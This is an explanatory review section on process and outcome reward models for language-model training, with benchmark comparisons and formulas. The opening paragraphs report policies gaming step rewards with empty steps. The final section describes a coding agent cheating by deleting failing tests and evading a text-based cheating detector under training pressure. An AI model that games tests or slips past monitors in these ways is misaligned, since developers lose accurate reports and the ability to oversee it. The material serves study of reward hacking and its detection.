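In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the PRM's assessment of the whole solution. The policies split their work into many trivially correct steps, though some merged it into fewer steps.

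*T1* (2026), which describes training agents to work in a computer terminal, warns that rewarding each passed test can similarly lead an agent to keep going just to pass more tests.

Summing step rewards can cause problems even when no steps are empty. In standard reinforcement learning, a step's credit includes its own reward and all later ones. If four steps earn 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.8, their credits are 0.7, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.8. Training then makes the first two steps more likely, even though the solution fails. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that this taught a model to write out its preliminary thinking and never solve the problem.

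### Rules that remove the incentive

The remedy from Cheng and colleagues is to replace the sum with the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest reward, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

All four steps in the example then get −0.8, and adding good steps doesn't raise the credit of any of them.

The researchers trained their PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K, so their results cover a case that the Monte Carlo experiments don't. Training collapsed almost immediately when it used the sum of the step rewards. When it used the minimum, PRM rewards led to about the same accuracy as answer checks in 30% of the training steps. This comparison doesn't count the cost of the human labels or equalize compute per step. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with PRM rewards plus answer checks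 on a tenth of the data, and it averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

The minimum doesn't stop every exploit. Some policies still shortened their solutions to a single step or none, which the researchers countered partly by changing the baseline for the advantages. Answer checks had weaknesses too, since training could collapse within five updates when the checker accepted long, repetitive solutions.

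Reward shaping also protects against empty steps. It adds rewards for progress to the final reward without changing which policy is best. In Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 version, the extra reward for a step is the change in a measure of progress $\Phi$. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final value of $\Phi$ minus its starting value.

An empty step barely changes the chance of success, so its reward is about 0. A policy also gains nothing by making a mistake and then correcting it, because the two changes cancel. To keep the best policy the same, $\Phi$ must have a fixed value, such as 0, once the solution is complete. Otherwise a policy could gain reward from an ending that looks promising but is wrong.

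The Monte Carlo credits in the first example are changes of this kind, where $\Phi$ is the estimated chance of success. If a learned model computes $\Phi$, a policy may still learn to produce text that raises the estimate without improving the solution.

A developer can also use step rewards only at the start of training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent. With a fixed weight on process rewards, those rewards kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, but the average score on three types of task was 0.568, hardly better than the 0.559 for outcome rewards alone.

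Step labels can also improve training when the policy receives no step rewards. In their main experiments, Rahman and colleagues used a PRM that judges every step and then the whole solution, but they based the policy's reward only on the PRM's final verdict. Another language model produced the step labels by majority vote over 16 attempts. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when the PRM explained its judgments in writing, 44.1% when it did not, and 43.9% when answer checks supplied the reward instead. The best result required a 14-billion-parameter PRM to write an assessment of every solution from a 7-billion-parameter policy, which takes far more compute than checking an answer.

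## Whether the advantage holds in new domains and longer outputs

Most experiments with step labels use mathematics, where a solution divides naturally into steps and annotators can usually agree on what counts as a mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) calls it an open question whether models trained on such labels can also find errors in medicine, law, language or biology. It is encouraging that the process reward model (PRM) from Lightman and colleagues kept its lead on new chemistry and physics exams, and that the hallucination probes from Obeso and colleagues also worked on mathematics.

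### Four reward models under one protocol

Lee and colleagues made a much broader comparison, first posted in October 2025. They trained outcome reward models (ORMs) and PRMs in two forms. A discriminative reward model reads a solution and outputs a score. A generative one first writes a check of the solution and then gives a verdict, "Yes" or "No". Its score is the average probability of "Yes" over $M$ written checks:

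$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(\text{Yes}\mid x, v^{(m)})}{p(\text{Yes}\mid x, v^{(m)}) + p(\text{No}\mid x, v^{(m)})}$$

Here $x$ is the question with its solution and $v^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th check. If three checks give "Yes" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the score is 0.4. The generative PRM also has to label each step in order, and it stops at the first one it labels wrong.

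QwQ-32B wrote the checks used to train the generative models, and only those that agreed with the labels were kept. A check for the ORM needed only the right final verdict, while one for the PRM had to match every step label up to the first error.

In mathematics, all four models learned from the human labels in PRM800K. For the ORMs, a solution counted as correct only if annotators had accepted every step, so both kinds of label came from the same judgments. When the reward models chose among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' result. The smaller discriminative ORM (1.5 billion parameters) did worse than majority voting.

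The generative models did better than both, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. So even in mathematics, step labels gave an advantage only to reward models that didn't write out their verification. The generative ORM is prompted to verify the solution step by step, which probably gives it some of the benefit of step labels without using any.

### The result in 14 domains

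Lee and colleagues ran the wider test on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, history, health and engineering. The training data contained about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. The outcome labels came from the answer key, while Llama-3.1-70B generated the step labels by looking for the first bad step.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each reward model picked one of 16 solutions. Five language models wrote the solutions.

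| Solutions from | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

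The discriminative PRM no longer leads the discriminative ORM, and the generative ORM is ahead in every row of the table. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive. That is fair with four solutions to choose from, when the generative PRM averaged 60.9% against 62.1% for the discriminative PRM, but with 16 solutions the two are level.

The generative ORM also led on GPQA-Diamond, a separate benchmark of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exam questions, both generative models did much better than the discriminative ones.

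The generative ORM needed 0.057 seconds per solution to reach this accuracy, over 100 times as long as either discriminative model. A developer who needs a faster model has to choose between the two discriminative models, where step labels made almost no difference.

### How errors compound over steps

Lee and colleagues offer longer solutions and noisier step labels as explanations for the PRMs' weaker results. Suppose a verifier accepts each correct step with probability $a < 1$ and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. If its errors are independent, a solution whose $T$ steps are all correct passes with probability $a^T$, which falls as $T$ grows.

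| Steps | Passes if $a = 0.98$ | Passes if $a = 0.996$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 20 | 67% | 92% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |

To treat 50-step solutions as well as 10-step ones, the verifier would have to cut its error rate per step from 2% to 0.4%.

In best-of-N, these false alarms do the most harm when the candidates differ in length. Suppose a five-step solution contains one wrong step, which the verifier misses 30% of the time. The solution passes with probability $0.98^4 \times 0.3 \approx 28\%$, while a flawless 80-step solution passes only 20% of the time.

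The verifier's errors may not be independent, though, because a verifier that misreads a symbol may reject every step that uses it. If it accepted or rejected steps in blocks of five, with a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each block, a flawless 50-step solution would pass 82% of the time.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general result that allows errors in nearby steps to cancel partly. Let $\Delta$ be the logarithm of the PRM's score for a solution minus the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is correct. Then

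$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a lower limit on the average variance of the error per step. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and those closer together have a covariance of at least $-\rho$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, $k = 2$ and $\rho = 0.001$, the bound is 0.06 for 10 steps and 0.30 for 50.

For ORMs, they prove an upper limit on the error that doesn't depend on the solution's length. But they assume much of what is in question, that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit however long the solution is. This may not hold, because an ORM may become less reliable as it reads more text. The PRM theorem applies to the product of the step scores, whereas the main experiments used the minimum. It also concerns how accurate the score is, while best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the solutions.

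The experimental evidence for a length effect is mixed. When the researchers grouped solutions by number of steps, both PRMs got considerably worse relative to the ORMs as solutions got longer. Across domains, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM but only −0.06 for the discriminative PRM. The correlations for the ORMs were 0.32 (discriminative) and 0.40 (generative), which could easily be chance with only 14 domains.

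### Solutions that recover from a mistake

A longer solution also gives a model more chances to correct itself. Suppose it writes "1,800 ÷ 4 = 400", then "Wait, 4 × 450 = 1,800, so the answer is 450." The usual training rule for PRMs labels the correction as wrong too, and taking the minimum of the step scores keeps the solution's score low.

Lee and colleagues tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The PRMs did particularly badly on them. Scaling the reward models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because the larger PRMs had learned the rule more thoroughly.

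The ORMs could have succeeded by memorizing the answers to the questions. To check, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the final step unchanged. Performance dropped sharply, so the ORMs were using the reasoning as well as the answer.

Some of these solutions may never correct the mistake, though, so the test also penalizes PRMs for rejecting reasoning that really is faulty.

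### Noise in step labels

Lee and colleagues corrupted the human labels in PRM800K to study the effect of mistakes in model-written step labels. They varied the share of solutions affected and the probability of flipping each step label in those solutions, then tested the PRMs on GSM8K solutions. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to this noise, while the generative PRM was more robust.

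Step labels are vulnerable to labelling errors partly because there are so many of them. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a flawless 10-step solution keeps all its correct labels only 60% of the time, while a single response-level label is correct 95% of the time. Training also stops at the first step marked as an error, so wrongly marking step 3 removes the seven correct steps after it. However, a labelling model's mistakes are not random flips, so the simulation doesn't measure how much they hurt the PRMs in the 14 domains.

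The generative PRM instead lost many of its long examples to the filter, because a written check of a long solution seldom matches every step label. The filter kept 28% of the checks for the generative PRM and 51% for the generative ORM. In engineering, it kept 13.5% and 37%.

The researchers measured the resulting shift in length by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one set of lengths would have to change to match another. The distance between training and test solutions was 3.1 steps for the generative PRM and 0.5 for the generative ORM. The generative PRM gained least over majority voting in the domains with the largest shifts.

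But the shift doesn't seem to explain much of its deficit. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the checks and reduced the distance to 2.0 steps, yet accuracy on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, compared with 70.0% for the generative ORM.

### Label quality or granularity?

The mathematics experiment is the better test of granularity, because both kinds of label came from the same human judgments. In the 14 domains, the outcome labels came from an answer key and the step labels from a language model. The subject, the length of the solutions and the quality of the step labels changed together, so we can't attribute the PRM's lost advantage to granularity alone.

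To improve the step labels, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash redo them, which replaced about 60% of the originals. The discriminative PRM's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM. This suggests that label quality explains part of the result, and it may explain more than the one-point gain, since Gemini's labels also contain mistakes. A cleaner test would have lawyers or doctors judge each step, then derive the response-level labels from those judgments, as the researchers did with PRM800K.

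The generative ORM's lead is also hard to attribute to coarser labels alone, because the filter left it with about 172,000 training examples, compared with 94,000 for the generative PRM. Still, model-written step labels added little outside mathematics, and a generative ORM was the best choice for a developer with an answer key, no expert annotators, and enough compute.

### Tool use

Step labels did much better than response labels in a study of agents that use tools. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of 485 questions that require a chain of calls to tools such as a search engine, a calculator or Python. Each step consists of a thought, a tool call and the tool's output. For training data, Llama-3.1-8B attempted other questions while GPT-4o judged each step and rewrote the bad ones. The ORM learned to tell preferred from rejected whole attempts, while the PRM did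 the same for individual steps. Both kinds of label came from GPT-4o's judgments, so label quality is less of a confound than in the 14-domain test.

When choosing among 30 attempts by the original Llama model, the PRM picked one with the right answer for 42.7% of the questions and the ORM for 23.9%. With a version of Llama fine-tuned on the preferred attempts, the PRM reached 60.3%, about 11 points ahead of the ORM. The PRM also led with only 10%, 25% or 50% of the training data. Its advantage was largest on the hardest questions, which needed 9 to 12 steps, so longer attempts did not cancel the benefit of step labels here.

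Nath and colleagues also trained PRMs with a separate label for each part of a step, both with and without the tool's output. The most fine-grained labels did not work best.

| Unit of the label | With the tool's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 60.3% | 55.4% |
| Part of a step | 49.5% | 45.7% |

With labels on parts of steps, the process reward model did about as well as the outcome reward model or worse. The researchers suggest that these labels may be noisy and may leave the model less freedom to learn what makes a step good.

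The PRM's success also depended on an unusual aggregation rule. The model reached 60.3% when each attempt was scored by its highest step score, but only 25.7% with the mean, 23.7% with the minimum and 23.1% with the product. A good step can't make up for a bad one in a proof, but an agent that makes a useless search can search again. The minimum would still penalize that agent for the useless search.

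The highest score tended to come from a late step, when the agent had most of the information it needed. In effect, the PRM often scored the attempt once, near the end. This is closer to how an ORM is used, although the PRM was trained on step labels. Nath and colleagues compared the aggregation rules on the benchmark that produced the main result, so the PRM's lead may be somewhat smaller on new tasks.

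### Token labels when the data changes

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) tests label granularity more directly. Distribution shift means that a model is given data unlike its training data. The paper's method, TOPL, uses labels to improve a language model that writes summaries, without a separate reward model.

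The training data contains summaries with planted errors, such as "October" in place of "November". The language model, with small adapters added to its layers, learns to classify each token as correct or corrupted. The researchers then remove the classifier but keep the adapters, and the model writes summaries as usual. A control version, SOPL, learns from one label per summary, 0 if the summary contains planted errors and 1 if it doesn't.

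The next table gives the average factuality score for Qwen3-8B on 11 summarization datasets not used in training. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for how well the source supported it.

| Training | Factuality score |
|---|---|
| TOPL, a label on each token | 0.871 |
| Imitating correct summaries | 0.853 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 0.847 |
| SOPL, one label per summary | 0.843 |

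Token labels improved the score by 0.027 over one label per summary. TOPL had the best average across the three language models, though it was not clearly the best method on Llama-3.1-8B. In machine translation, TOPL did best on a new test set after training on word-level quality labels.

Other methods that used token-level labels did worse than TOPL, so the training objective matters as well as the unit of the label. When Huang and colleagues assigned the token labels at random, the Llama and Gemma models got substantially worse, as expected, but Qwen3-8B still improved on its untrained version. Some of Qwen's gain therefore comes from something other than the information in the labels. TOPL also trains a model to write rather than to judge, so the study is only indirect evidence about detectors and reward models.

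### How a coarse label can teach the wrong cue

Fine-grained labels might help under distribution shift because they narrow what a model can learn. A response-level label doesn't identify which feature of the response the label is based on, so training can reinforce any feature that often occurs with it. If most of the false answers in a training set are long, a detector can reduce its loss by flagging long answers. That detector would do well on similar data but badly on short false answers.

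Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, show how much a label's meaning can affect what a detector learns. They gave a coding agent, Qwen3-8B, prompts that invited it to cheat, for example by deleting a test that its code would fail. They compare two labels, one recording whether the agent tried to cheat and the other whether the cheating worked, meaning that the code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. Both are response-level labels, each covering a whole attempt of up to three rounds of coding, so the study doesn't compare response-level with fine-grained labels.

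If the agent deletes one failing test but another test still fails, the attempt is positive under the first label and negative under the second. In a setting where the agent could edit the tests, the researchers trained detectors on each label, using the same number of positive examples from the same problems. They used AUC to measure how well the detectors ranked cheating attempts above honest ones on the same problem. One detector reads activations from when the agent wrote its code, and the other reads activations after an added question about whether the agent was truthful.

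| Detector | Label | All attempts | Attempts that failed the visible tests | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding activations | Tried to cheat | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.908 |
| Coding activations | Cheated successfully | 0.435 | 0.471 | 0.851 |
| Honesty question | Tried to cheat | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.933 |
| Honesty question | Cheated successfully | 0.177 | 0.158 | 0.930 |

The detectors trained on successful cheating worked well on code that passed the tests. On code that failed, they did worse than chance, ranking cheating below honest work. They had partly learned to detect whether the code passed. Their scores predicted passing with AUCs of 0.849 and 0.654, while detectors trained on attempted cheating had AUCs below 0.5.

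Jiang and colleagues point out that passing the tests is only part of the explanation, because the second label also directly trained the detectors to treat failed cheating as negative. When they left failed cheating out of the training data, the AUC over all attempts rose to 0.509 and 0.648, still far below that of the detectors trained on attempted cheating.

A label on the deleted test would have avoided this problem, because the deletion is there whether or not the cheating works. But a response-level label about the behaviour also avoided it. The gap was also smaller when the agent couldn't edit the tests. On failed attempts in that setting, one detector scored 0.997 with the first label and 0.992 with the second.

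Training on the better label didn't guarantee that a detector would work on other data. A detector that pools token scores with attention fell from an AUC of 0.982 on the main test set to 0.917 on a different set of coding tasks, and one that pools them with MultiMax fell from 0.987 to 0.634.

Jiang and colleagues found another misleading cue during reinforcement learning, when they penalized the agent using a word-frequency detector also trained on whole-attempt labels. By step 240, the detector's AUC on the agent's passing code had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The agent was still cheating, but its code now contained few comments, which suggests that the detector had relied on their wording. A detector that read the agent's activations and was not used in this training still caught 96% of the cheating.
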